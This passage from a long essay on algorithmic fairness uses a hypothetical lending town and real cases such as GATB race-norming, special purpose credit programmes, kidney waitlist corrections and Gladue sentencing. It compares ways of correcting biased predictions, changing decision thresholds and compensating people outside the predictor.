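The result requires A to be large enough that mistakes about it add substantially to the total error, and outcomes not to be too random. It holds, for example, when B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, even if most of B's repayments are missing or mislabelled. Requiring equal approval rates instead fails under the kinds of bias Blum and Stangl consider. Adding equal false positive rates to the original constraint works when good outcomes are missing from the files, but not when staff have mislabelled them.

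Counting B's recorded repayments more heavily can also work. In the example, counting each one three times would restore the right rule. But the correction has to match the errors in the records. Suppose 20 members of B repaid and 60 defaulted, but the files then lost 40 of those defaults and staff recorded 10 of the repayments as defaults. The files now contain 10 repayments and 30 defaults. The repayment share is still one in four, so a lender that compares it with A's would find nothing to correct, even though half the people who repaid are recorded as defaulters.

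The most important assumption is that the groups truly have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl say this may not be realistic everywhere, but suggest it fits some offences where arrest rates differ far more than behaviour does. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and patterns of data, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair in the true data.

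In the larger town, the lender's files are correct. With a risk limit of 15 percent, it approves 720 of the 880 members of A who would repay, or 82 percent, and 180 of the 820 in B, or 22 percent. Equal opportunity would forbid this difference, but imposing it would not recover a better rule. The lender would have to approve people whose risk it has correctly estimated at 20 percent, or refuse people whose risk it has correctly estimated at 10 percent. The theorem therefore supports the constraint when the lender's records are faulty but not when they accurately reflect unjust facts, even though the constraint looks the same in both cases.

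### Accurate about which world?

Researchers have tried to compare the two cases by simulation, where they know the true values because they generate the data themselves. Baumann's dissertation includes a program, first published in 2023, that generates data with chosen types of bias. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues built on it to study three types separately. By their definitions, label bias means that the recorded outcome is wrong. Measurement bias means that the outcome is right but a feature is wrong, as when "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. Historical bias covers unjust facts, such as incomes that discrimination has actually lowered.

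Their method requires the developer to write down how the bias arose. A developer might specify, for instance, that loan officers turned down 10 percent of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could have repaid. The computer searches for the unbiased predictor that would have produced the biased files under that assumption. For all three types, the method came close to a predictor trained on unbiased data when the assumptions were right. Standard corrections usually made the groups' average scores equal, but lost accuracy. They did this even when the groups really did differ, whereas the new method removed only the part of the difference that came from the bias.

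The developer has to supply the size of the bias. Adriaensen and colleagues explain that a computer can't reliably learn both the bias and the predictor from the same files, since different combinations fit equally well. Small errors in the assumed size didn't change their results much, and a small sample of correct records can be enough to estimate the size. They tested the method on data about 856 real students, from a study in which other researchers had primed people to underrate the male students. It beat the standard corrections but didn't match a predictor trained on actual exam results.

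Accuracy means something different in the tests for historical and measurement bias, so these results don't show that the two are equally easy to correct. Adriaensen and colleagues score every predictor on unbiased data. For label and measurement bias, those data record what real people did, but for historical bias they represent what people would have done without the discrimination. In the town, the path-specific correction would do very well on the historical-bias test, because B's default rate would have been 12 percent without the ban, but the lender would still lose money on 180 defaults. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using such predictions to give people opportunities despite their low incomes. That is a reason to use the scores for some decisions, but it doesn't make them accurate forecasts.

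*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), a simulation study, supports the more optimistic view of faulty records. It compares a decision-maker who learns only from observed outcomes with one who also considers unobserved outcomes, such as whether refused applicants would have repaid. With no bias in the data, the second decision-maker makes less profit. Even a little measurement bias in the outcome eliminates this disadvantage, and as the bias grows, the second does better on both profit and fairness. The simulations illustrate mechanisms and don't test a finished product, so the pattern is more informative than the size of the differences.

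The table shows what each correction does in the town when the files are accurate but the facts they record are unjust. The last column gives the error, measured as the average squared difference between a borrower's score and their true risk, both in points.

| Change to the predictor | Average score, A / B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 18% | 0 |
| Average the group out | 12% / 18% | 0 |
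| Path-specific correction for the ban | 12% / 12% | 22.5 |
| Repair all files, including new applicants' | 15% / 15% | 21 |
| Drop district | 15% / 15% | 25 |
| Add 3 points for A and subtract 3 for B | 15% / 15% | 9 |

Every method that closes the gap makes the predictions less accurate, but some do so much more than others. The last method, which uses group openly and keeps the difference between North and South, has the least error. Dropping district produces the same averages with almost three times the error. The path-specific correction is the only one that lowers the total number of defaults the lender expects, from 300 to 240, so somebody has to pay for the losses from the other 60.

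A partial correction causes much less error than a full one. If the lender predicts 12.5 percent for North and 17.5 percent for South, it halves the gap between the groups, but the squared error is 6.25, a quarter of the error from dropping district.

The loss of accuracy also depends on where people live. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study insurers that sort customers into classes, charge everyone in a class the same, and shift money between classes to change what each group pays on average. They prove that the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a given shift depends on how the groups are distributed across the classes. To lower B's average score by half a point and raise A's by the same amount, the lender has to move each district's score by about 0.8 points. If only 60 percent of B lived in South and 60 percent of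 A in North, it would have to move them by 2.5 points, and the added squared error would be nine times as large. Closing the gap completely would add 25 to the squared error in either case, but the gap is 6 points in the first and only 2 in the second.

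## Changing the decision and leaving the prediction alone

When the lender's files were already correct, every change that closed the gap between A and B made its scores less accurate. The lender could instead keep its scores, 10 percent in North and 20 percent in South, and change who gets a loan at a given score.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that wanting a fairer outcome is no reason to train a different predictor. They say a college that wants more students from a disadvantaged group should predict each applicant's success as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then set a different threshold for each group. They tested this by simulating college admissions. According to Inside Higher Ed, they used records from a national study of students that began in 1988 and looked for applicants likely to earn good grades. Including race in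 the prediction could improve both the fairness of the result and the quality of the students admitted.

A race-blind predictor has to treat a given test score the same way for everyone. If the same score means different things in two groups, the predictor will rank some applicants wrongly, and moving the threshold later won't correct the ranking.

### Equal approval in the town

If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,500 and a default costs it $8,500, its limit of 15 percent makes sense because that is the risk at which it breaks even. On average, a loan in North earns $500 and a loan in South loses $500. With one limit for everybody, the lender approves 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B. To approve 80 percent of both groups, it also has to lend to 600 of the 800 members of B in South. All 800 have the same score, so the lender would have to choose the 600 by drawing lots.

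| Rule | Loans to A / B | Expected defaults, A / B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit of 15 percent | 800 / 200 | 80 / 20 | $500,000 |
| Add 600 members of B in South | 800 / 800 | 80 / 140 | $200,000 |
| Ignore district and approve 80 percent of each group by lot | 800 / 800 | 96 / 144 | $0 |
| Add 600 people in South, whatever their group | 920 / 680 | 104 / 116 | $200,000 |
| Approve everyone | 1,000 / 1,000 | 120 / 180 | $0 |
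| Refuse 600 members of A in North | 200 / 200 | 20 / 20 | $200,000 |

The second and third rows support Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. Both rules approve A and B at the same rate, but the lender that ignores district gets 20 more defaults and makes no profit.

Supporters of separate thresholds can point to the 480 additional members of B who would get a loan and repay it. The 600 extra loans would raise the approval rate among B's repayers from 22 to 80 percent, close to A's 82 percent. They would cost the lender $300,000, or $625 for each additional borrower who repays.

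Opponents can point to the 200 members of A in South, who have the same 20 percent risk and of whom 160 would repay. They have no chance of a loan, while a neighbour from B has a three-in-four chance. Concern for people who are badly off can't justify this difference. If a repaid loan in South is worth an extra $625 to the town because people there have few other ways to borrow, it is worth that much whoever receives it. To favour B, the lender needs a reason that concerns the group, such as Eidelson's worry about inequality along visible group lines, or the ban that sent B's families to South. The rule in the fourth row treats neighbours alike at the same cost, but it leaves approval rates of 92 percent for A and 68 percent for B.

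The last row shows a danger in making equal approval rates the goal. The lender can also reach that goal by turning away 600 safe borrowers from A, which hurts them and helps nobody. It would earn as much that way as by lending to 600 more members of B. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often harm people in marginalized groups and can even leave every group worse off.

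A different argument for separate thresholds is that the same decision can do more harm to one group than to another. Marilyn Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that tools for assessing defendants before trial should lower black defendants' risk scores, because in an unjust society detention does more damage to black communities. Zhang also cites studies in which people detained for a few days went on to offend more than similar people released sooner. If detention caused the difference, wrongly detaining someone can make the public less safe. The argument about unequal harm rests on group averages, though, and a court could instead ask about each defendant's job and children.

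### Thresholds and faulty records

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument for using an accurate predictor to situations where the data are biased. In its example, an employer suspects that performance reviews underrate a disadvantaged group. The paper recommends predicting the reviews anyway and setting a lower cutoff for that group.

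Changing the threshold would work for the lender's uncorrected files. A predictor that uses group gives members of B in South a score of 25 percent when their true risk is 20. If the lender knows this, raising its limit for them by 5 points has the same effect as correcting the files. But a threshold applies to a whole group and can't change how its members are ranked. For example, the hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs ranked some healthier Black patients ahead of sicker ones. A lower threshold would have brought more Black patients into the programme, but not necessarily the sickest.

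Rambachan and colleagues also consider private employers, some of whom are prejudiced. Extra features help an honest employer predict performance, but a prejudiced one can use them to screen people out. In their model, regulators should allow every predictive feature only if employers disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. This result assumes that applicants with the same features are equally productive on average in both groups, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination. A regulator that also wanted to undo the effects of the town's ban would need to do more.

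### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service, which helps state agencies match job-seekers with employers, once used a method very close to separate thresholds. Its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured reasoning, perception and physical coordination. On average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, roughly the distance between the 16th percentile and the median.

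In 1981 the service introduced a new scoring system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. It had three steps:

1. Staff combined an applicant's results into a score for each of five families of jobs.
2. They converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was black, Hispanic or everyone else.
3. They sent employers the applicants with the highest percentiles.

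For machinist and similar jobs, a score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and a white applicant at about the 38th. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, and applicants didn't know about the adjustment. By 1991 agencies in more than 30 states were using the system.

The Justice Department called this reverse discrimination in 1986. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Justice and Labor Departments reached opposite conclusions about whether the adjustments were fair and legal. The Labor Department, which ran the service, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the test, and the academy's committee reported in 1989.

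In *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the National Academies committee puts the average correlation between test scores and job performance at about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The scores didn't underpredict black applicants' job performance, and if anything slightly overpredicted it. The committee still thought it unfair to rank everyone by raw score, and used a study of 136 working carpenters to explain why.

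| Carpenters | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Poor workers among those who passed the test | 9 of 69, or 13% | 5 of 13, or 38% |
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71, or 15% | 8 of 16, or 50% |

The first row suggests that the test was too generous to black carpenters, and the second that it was too harsh. The same dispute arose over COMPAS 27 years later, but the committee already saw that an imperfect test usually can't satisfy both sides. It gave priority to the second row, reasoning that a test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

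To give equally good workers equal chances, the committee proposed adding points to minority scores. Write m for the gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and r for the correlation between score and performance. Groups that are m apart on the test should be about r × m apart in performance. That difference in performance accounts for r × r × m of the gap in scores. The rest separates people who would do the job equally well, so

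adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

With r at 0.3 and m at 1, the adjustment is 0.91. This is nearly the whole gap, so ranking people within their groups gives almost the same result. If the test were perfect, the adjustment would be zero, even for applicants who were less skilled because they had gone to bad schools. The committee's method therefore corrects for errors in the test but not for past injustice.

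If the service referred 20 percent of majority applicants to an employer by raw score, it would refer only 4 percent of minority applicants. The committee estimated that ranking within groups would raise the minority rate to 20 percent and lower the scores' correlation with performance only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20. The loss would be trivial for an employer that hired one applicant in three, but larger for one that could choose among 10 or 20 people for each job.

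Unlike the town's loans, jobs are limited, so referring a black applicant could mean leaving out a white one. The committee suggested referring everyone who qualified under either ranking to employers. It also wanted employers to see each applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. That chance was 40 percent for the average black applicant and 50 percent for the average white applicant, a much smaller gap than the one between their raw percentiles.

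Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, reports opponents' objections and adds others. Low scorers of every race suffer from the test's errors, but the adjustment went to all black and Hispanic applicants and only to them. It also helped mainly the high scorers in those groups, because the service filled its lists from the top. The objection about low scorers is serious, and the committee had partly conceded it. The 200 members of A in South could make the same complaint. Gottfredson also accuses the committee of presenting a political choice as science. The formula does follow from its assumptions, but it can't settle whether to give equal chances to equally good workers or to people with equal scores.

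The Labor Department suspended the adjustments, and Congress then outlawed them, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* reports. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding 5 points to a group's scores selects the same people as lowering its cutoff by 5, so it makes sense to ban both. The EEOC's official text of the law, *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), includes a clause that leaves lawful affirmative action alone, but the ban on adjusting employment tests still stands.

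### Choosing among equally accurate models

A company that can't use separate thresholds may still have a choice of predictors. Many models can often predict the same outcome equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models might each be right about 80 percent of people but wrong about different people, so one may approve more of a disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender can predict default equally well from savings or from a record of paying rent on time. If old refusals have left B with few savings but haven't affected whether its members pay rent on time, the model based on rent will refuse fewer of them at no cost to the lender.

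In some US discrimination cases, a person can win by showing that an equally effective rule would have produced a smaller gap between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

There is no settled definition of "equally effective." *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several standards that lenders use. Some lenders accept an alternative model whose accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, or within its margin of error. Others accept one that is less accurate than the current model but better than the model before it.

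The simplest way to search is to train the same kind of model many times with small random changes, such as a different sample of the files, and keep the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried this with up to 100 models on a standard dataset. As they trained more models, the one they picked had a smaller gap on new data, with no loss in usefulness, but it was also less likely to be the model with the smallest gap on that data.

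A company could keep searching for a less discriminatory model forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for stopping. The company decides in advance how large an improvement would justify the cost of training another model, and it stops once the paper's method shows that the next model's expected improvement is very probably smaller than that. On public credit and housing data, the expected gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10.

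Searching after the fact creates a different problem, because someone who already has the lender's records can invent a rule that approves exactly the old applicants who repaid and all of the new applicants. The rule has perfect accuracy in the old files and no gap in the new ones, but it is useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts must judge whether an alternative would reasonably work on future applicants. They also prove that finding the best model can take an impractical amount of computation, but that a company with full information could efficiently find one close to it.

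What the lender knows about its applicants matters more in the town. Suppose we measure a rule's usefulness by the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves. With its limit of 15 percent, the lender approves 53 percent of repayers and 33 percent of defaulters, a difference of about 20 points. A theorem from Laufer and colleagues implies that rules with equal approval rates exist at every level of usefulness up to about 96 points. The best of them approves 820 repayers from each group and nobody else. To use that rule, the lender would have to know who will repay, but it knows only where people live, so training more models on its files would produce the same two scores.

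The search also doesn't account for how correlations arose. It favours the model with the smallest gap between groups, even if that model relies on a correlation that injustice created and another model doesn't.

### Using a score to help

A high risk score doesn't have to lead to a refusal. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025), which proposed the counterfactual independence test, argues that failing the test counts against using evidence to burden people but in favour of using it to help them. The paper holds that if people in some minority communities have a higher risk of diabetes partly because of past and present injustice, this strengthens the case for using the prediction to offer them preventive care. Likewise, a city could respond to crime data with better street lighting or community mediation instead of more stop-and-frisk searches. Evidence that passes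 the test can support either kind of response. A blood alcohol test, for example, can lead to a driving ban or to counselling.

If refused mortgages explain the extra defaults in South, the lender could use the 20 percent score to decide who gets help building savings. If that help lowered the risk to 10 percent, a loan in South would earn $500 instead of losing $500. The lender could then spend up to $500 per borrower on the help and lend to the whole district without a loss. Members of A would get the same offer as their neighbours.

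Whether an unjust cause strengthens the case for help is less clear. Someone whose risk of diabetes is genetic may gain just as much from preventive care, and a family that loses wages in a flood needs savings as much as one whose grandparents couldn't get a mortgage. The injustice may matter more for deciding who should pay. Help and punishment can also be hard to tell apart. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that residents may experience extra police patrols as either, depending on how the officers behave. A loan can also burden a borrower who can't repay it.

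### What happens afterwards

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose customers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. In one simulation, repaying added 75 points and defaulting took away 150, so lending raised a group's average score only if more than two-thirds of the borrowers repaid.

The 600 members of B in South would do well by this standard, because 80 percent of them would repay and the group's scores would rise by 30 points on average. But the other 120 would default and lose 150 points each, and they may find it harder to borrow again. The first town's applicants with a 60 percent risk of default would lose 60 points on average. Loans with a risk between 15 and 33 percent would cost the lender money but raise the borrowers' average score.

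Liu and colleagues ran the simulation with real US credit scores. Requiring equal approval rates lowered black borrowers' average score under one assumption about how much defaults cost the bank, but not under another.

People may also change their behaviour in anticipation of a decision. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to train and employers who see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result. Suppose a good job pays $10,000 more than the alternative, and 80 percent of trained workers pass the test but only 20 percent of untrained workers do. The value of training then depends on whom the employer hires.

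| Employer's policy towards B | Chance of the job, trained / untrained | Value of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody | 0% / 0% | $0 |
| Hires those who pass | 80% / 20% | $6,000 |
| Hires those who pass and half of those who fail | 90% / 60% | $3,000 |
| Hires everyone | 100% / 100% | $0 |

If employers have been refusing everyone in B, a quota gives B's members a reason to train. But if a quota makes employers so lenient that they hire many people who fail, training is worth less than it would be under equal standards. Coate and Loury proved that even when two groups start out with equal abilities, employers under such a policy can end up correctly believing that one is less qualified. The policy might then have to continue forever. Gottfredson and a co-author similarly predicted that adjusting GATB scores would make permanent the inequalities it was supposed to remove.

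The model seems to fit the GATB poorly. Black applicants had to outscore other black applicants, so doing better on the test still improved their chances. The model does apply to the town, where people in South gain nothing by saving as long as the lender looks only at district, whether the lender refuses them all or picks 600 by lot.

Studies of real policies have been more encouraging than the pessimistic version of the model. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied US workplaces that became subject to federal affirmative action rules when their companies won government contracts. The black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points within five years, and kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller thinks the growth continued partly because employers had learned to screen applicants better.

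Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied incentives more directly. After a 2003 Supreme Court decision allowed universities in three states to consider race again, racial gaps in school grades, attendance and admission test scores narrowed, and white students' test scores didn't fall. Both studies cover only moderate preferences in hiring and education, so they don't show how borrowers would respond to a lender that approved 600 of them by lot.

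## Compensation outside the predictor

Changing a score doesn't change the risk behind it, so somebody has to pay for the difference. In the larger town, the path-specific correction for the old ban lowers the scores of B's 800 borrowers in South from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. The river still floods, and 180 members of B default when the lender has planned for 120. Suppose the lender lends everyone $10,000, loses the whole loan in a default, and charges each borrower the predicted loss in advance. The 800 borrowers then pay $1,250 each, but defaults cost the lender an average of $2,000 per loan in this group, which leaves it $600,000 short.

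If all 2,000 borrowers share the bill, it comes to $300 each. The table compares this with other ways of paying.

| Who covers the $600,000 | Extra charge per person | Total charge, A in South | Total charge, B in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 borrowers | $300 | $2,300 | $1,550 |
| The 1,000 members of A | $600 | $2,600 | $1,250 |
| The 1,000 borrowers in North | $600 | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| The lender or the town's taxpayers | none for borrowers | $2,000 | $1,250 |

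If all borrowers share the bill, the 200 members of A in South would pay $300 more than their own loans cost, to help neighbours with the same risk. The 200 members of B in North would also pay the extra $300, and the correction gives them nothing. Charging only North spares everyone in South and takes the money from people who live on drier land, though a fifth of them belong to B.

The lender's owners had nothing to do with the ban, and may stop lending in the town if they have to cover the loss. The council passed the ban, so it has the clearest duty to pay. It would have to use taxes, some of which B's members pay, but with 6,000 taxpayers the cost would be only $100 each. If refused mortgages had caused the extra defaults, the duty to pay would fall on the banks that refused them, or on whoever has since bought them, and not on a lender that opened last year.

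### What one insurer can't do alone

Hellman's insurer would soon be at a competitive disadvantage if it charged abuse victims the ordinary price, unless a law required its rivals to do the same. Even then, insurers could discriminate in ways that a law covering only prices would not prevent. According to Barry and Charpentier, US life insurers at the end of the 19th century charged everyone the same premium but paid claims differently according to skin colour.

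Banning one feature also leaves the others in place. In 2011 a European Union court ruled that insurers may not set prices by sex. *Choosing how to discriminate* (Loi and Christen, 2021) reports that British men still paid more than women on average for car insurance afterwards, because some insurers considered the type of car and whether the owner had modified it. If the objection was that careful men were paying for other men's driving, the ban did some good, since a man with an ordinary car no longer pays extra for his sex.

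Barry and Charpentier take the ruling to imply that customers can fairly pay for risks they choose, while the community should bear the rest. This principle is hard to apply to a flood plain. Some people argue that anyone who lives in a risky area has chosen to, and others reply that poorer families can't afford to live anywhere else. In the town, an insurer would also have to know which members of B the ban had forced to live in South.

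Even when the law fixes the price, insurers have a reason to avoid customers who cost more than they pay. They might advertise elsewhere, or offer poor cover for the conditions those customers have. Risk adjustment removes much of this incentive. A regulator estimates what each insurer's customers will cost, and moves money from insurers with cheaper customers to those with more expensive ones:

payment = number of customers × (insurer's average expected cost − market average)

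An insurer whose customers are cheaper than average gets a negative payment, so it pays in. Take the earlier market of 1,000 customers, in which 20 abuse victims have expected claims of $200, the other 980 have expected claims of $100, and everyone pays $102. Suppose one insurer covers 500 people, including all 20 victims, and a rival covers the other 500. Expected claims are $104 per customer for the first insurer and $100 for the rival. The rival therefore pays in 500 × $2, or $1,000, and the first insurer receives it. Both break even, and neither gains by turning Amy away.

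US health insurers have worked under a system like this since 2014, when the Affordable Care Act stopped them from charging sick people more. Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands have similar systems. The regulator wants the most accurate prediction of risk it can get, but uses it to set what insurers pay each other, not what customers pay.

However, if the regulator's formula relies on past spending, like the hospital algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were, insurers will receive too little money to give those patients the care they have been missing. Insurers also gain by recording as many diagnoses as they can.

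The town's lenders could set up a similar fund. Each would pay in $300 per loan and draw out $750 for every member of B it lent to in South, so a lender with customers only in North would contribute too. But if half of North's borrowers chose not to borrow, the levy on the remaining loans would rise to $400, which might put off more of them. Health systems limit this problem by subsidising insurance or requiring people to have it, but nobody would want to require people to take out loans.

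### Loans for people whom lenders once shut out

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, has allowed special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on easier terms to a group that would otherwise struggle to get it. Many lenders were wary of them. Benton (2022) reported in *Overview of Special Purpose Credit Programs Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* that some feared a programme for a protected group would itself break the rules against disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group. Federal agencies issued guidance between 2020 and 2022 to reassure lenders.

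Several large banks then started or expanded programmes. The National Housing Conference (NHC) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which offered $5,000 towards buying a home in 6,700 minority neighbourhoods. Axios' *Why "zero-down" mortgages are gaining ground* (2022) reports that Bank of America had offered similar grants since 2019. The grants had accompanied $9.5 billion in mortgages to 36,000 people. The bank lent $14.5 billion in mortgages in just three months of 2022, so these loans were a small part of its business.

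It is unclear from those totals how many of the borrowers could have bought a home anyway. Twin Cities Habitat, a charity in Minnesota, has published more detailed results for its programme for US-born Black descendants of enslaved people, which began in 2022. The programme gives each household up to $50,000, accepts credit scores as low as 580, and provides classes and coaching. *Advancing Black Homeownership Program Sees Impactful Results* reports that 59 of 119 participants had bought homes, and that the success rate for such households in the charity's homeownership work had risen from 11 to 47 percent.

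The charity had paid out $1.48 million, or about $25,000 for each home bought. That figure excludes other expenses. The Star Tribune's *Program aims to close racial gap by helping prospective Black homeowners* put the pilot's total cost at $2.5 million a year. A gift from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott covered part of that cost.

Research in Action (2025), a research group that had advised the charity, found a smaller improvement. It counted how many applicants the charity accepted and how many went on to buy.

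| Twin Cities Habitat | 2018–2020 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, Black descendants of enslaved people | 15% | 60% |
| Accepted, white households | 28% | 58% |
| Bought a home, Black descendants of enslaved people | 8% | 22% |
| Bought a home, white households | 16% | 23% |

The gap in purchases almost disappeared, but the rate among white households, who couldn't join the special programme, also rose, by 7 points. The charity had also dropped a requirement of 350 hours of volunteer work, relaxed its criminal background checks and paid for childcare. If such changes caused the white increase and helped everyone equally, the special programme could account for about 7 of the 14 points gained by Black households. The numbers are also small. The largest subgroup of these Black households had 68 applicants in the later period, of whom 13 had bought or had a date to buy.

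Neither account gives default rates, which matter because a loan that fails can leave a family worse off. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that mortgages with no down payment generally perform worse, since owners without equity lose little by walking away when prices fall. A grant towards the down payment should reduce that risk, because the family owns part of the home from the start. A lower credit-score requirement could increase it, unless the old requirement was turning away people who would have repaid.

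### The programmes in 2026

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed federal policy by barring special purpose programmes that involve a commercial lender from selecting people by race, colour, national origin or sex. These programmes may still select by religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be denied credit because of that characteristic. Consumer groups objected that no lender would supply this evidence, because doing so would mean admitting that it would otherwise break the law.

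Supporters of the change told the CFPB that the programmes discriminated against everyone outside the chosen group. As a compromise, an industry group suggested that lenders designing a programme should document the barriers the chosen group faced and review the need for the programme every three years. The CFPB adopted its original proposal instead. Charities that work without a commercial lender can apparently continue their programmes.

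In August seven agencies withdrew the 2022 guidance. They wrote in the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (Federal Register, 2026) that federal law doesn't authorise general remedial programmes "absent specific cases of unlawful discrimination". The Federal Reserve withdrew the guidance separately, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Some banks had already closed their programmes, as Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*.

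The demand for specific cases works when a borrower can show that a particular bank wrongly refused her. It works badly in the town, where the ban certainly sent hundreds of families to South but few of today's borrowers could prove that theirs was one of them.

The ICBA, which represents community banks, had opposed the change because programmes that can't consider race or sex do less to extend credit in underserved areas (ICBA, *Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026). On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

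### Giving people the savings

*Beyond Fairness* proposes a larger remedy called reparative algorithms. A lending algorithm takes a Black applicant's low wealth as given, so a refusal can look fair even though past policies kept Black families from owning homes and building wealth. The paper uses mortgage and census data to show how housing discrimination affected each racial group's starting wealth, and estimates the cost of redressing the harm through lending.

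The first town can illustrate such a calculation. Of 100 Southside applicants, 60 lack savings to cover three months of payments, and each of them has a 60 percent risk of default. If three months of payments come to $6,000, giving that sum to all 60 would cost $360,000. If lenders had treated the districts alike, perhaps only 20 would lack the savings. The old refusals would then account for about 40 of the 60 cases, or $240,000. Somebody would have to decide whether the remaining $120,000 was also owed or was ordinary help for people without savings.

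A corrected score treats applicants as if they had the savings, so all 60 might get loans, and 36 would still default. If a grant gave them the savings and this lowered their default rate to 10 percent, the rate for other borrowers with savings, only 6 would default. With loans of $10,000 and a total loss on each default, the grants would prevent $300,000 of losses.

This works only if savings themselves prevent default. If thrift leads people both to save and to repay, a grant will help a family through one bad month but won't make it thriftier. The lender could find out by giving grants to a randomly chosen 30 of the 60 and comparing how many in each half repay. That would be a better test than any analysis of its old files, because nobody in them received savings at random.

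Current grants are small compared with the losses they address. One commenter on the CFPB's rule put white families' typical net worth at about $300,000 and Black families' at $45,000. The same commenter said that only 2 percent of the $120 billion in housing that the federal government subsidised between 1934 and 1962 went to people who weren't white. If that is roughly right, the government has a stronger duty to pay than most of today's lenders. It could also reach people who have never applied for a mortgage because they have too little money, and who can't be helped by any change to a lender's predictor.

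### Restoring waiting time for a kidney

Compensation can take forms other than money. US doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on a blood test, and a version in common use until recently multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. Patients not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted result of 20 got an estimate of about 23, and couldn't start building up waiting time until the unadjusted result fell to about 17. If the result fell by 3 points a year, this took about 11 months.

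The national transplant network banned these formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner and to restore their lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which managed the waiting list.

Because hospitals were correcting model bias, they could calculate how much waiting time to restore by reworking the old test results without the multiplier. Nobody can do the same for B's borrowers, since no record shows where their families would have lived without the ban. Restoring waiting time also doesn't change any unjust causes of kidney disease. If worse medical care causes more Black patients' kidneys to fail, a correct formula will record those failures accurately.

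Kidneys are scarce, so moving thousands of people up the list moved others down. The people moved down did nothing wrong, but they lost places they had held only because of the error. Moving them down is easier to justify than charging a member of A in South for a ban that did not benefit that person. The remedy came too late for patients who had died waiting.

### Sentencing in Canada

Courts can also consider past injustice when sentencing. In 1996 Canada's parliament told judges to consider all reasonable alternatives to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. The country's Supreme Court explained in *R v Gladue* (1999) that a judge must consider the background that may have helped bring the person to court, such as poverty, displacement or a broken family, and what kind of sentence would suit someone with their Indigenous heritage. The court expected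 this to make less difference to sentences for the most serious and violent crimes.

Lawyers often present an offender's background in a Gladue report, which may contain many of the same facts as a risk assessment. Unemployment, addiction and a childhood in care tend to raise a person's predicted risk of reoffending, but under *Gladue* they can also reduce how much blame the person deserves. The judge can therefore accept the prediction as accurate and still give a shorter sentence. A lender has no equivalent option, because loan decisions don't depend on blame.

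In *R v Ipeelee* (2012) the Supreme Court added that offenders don't have to prove that a particular injustice caused their crime. This avoids the problem of finding the 600 borrowers whom the ban sent to South. It also means a judge may make allowances for a history that had little to do with the offence.

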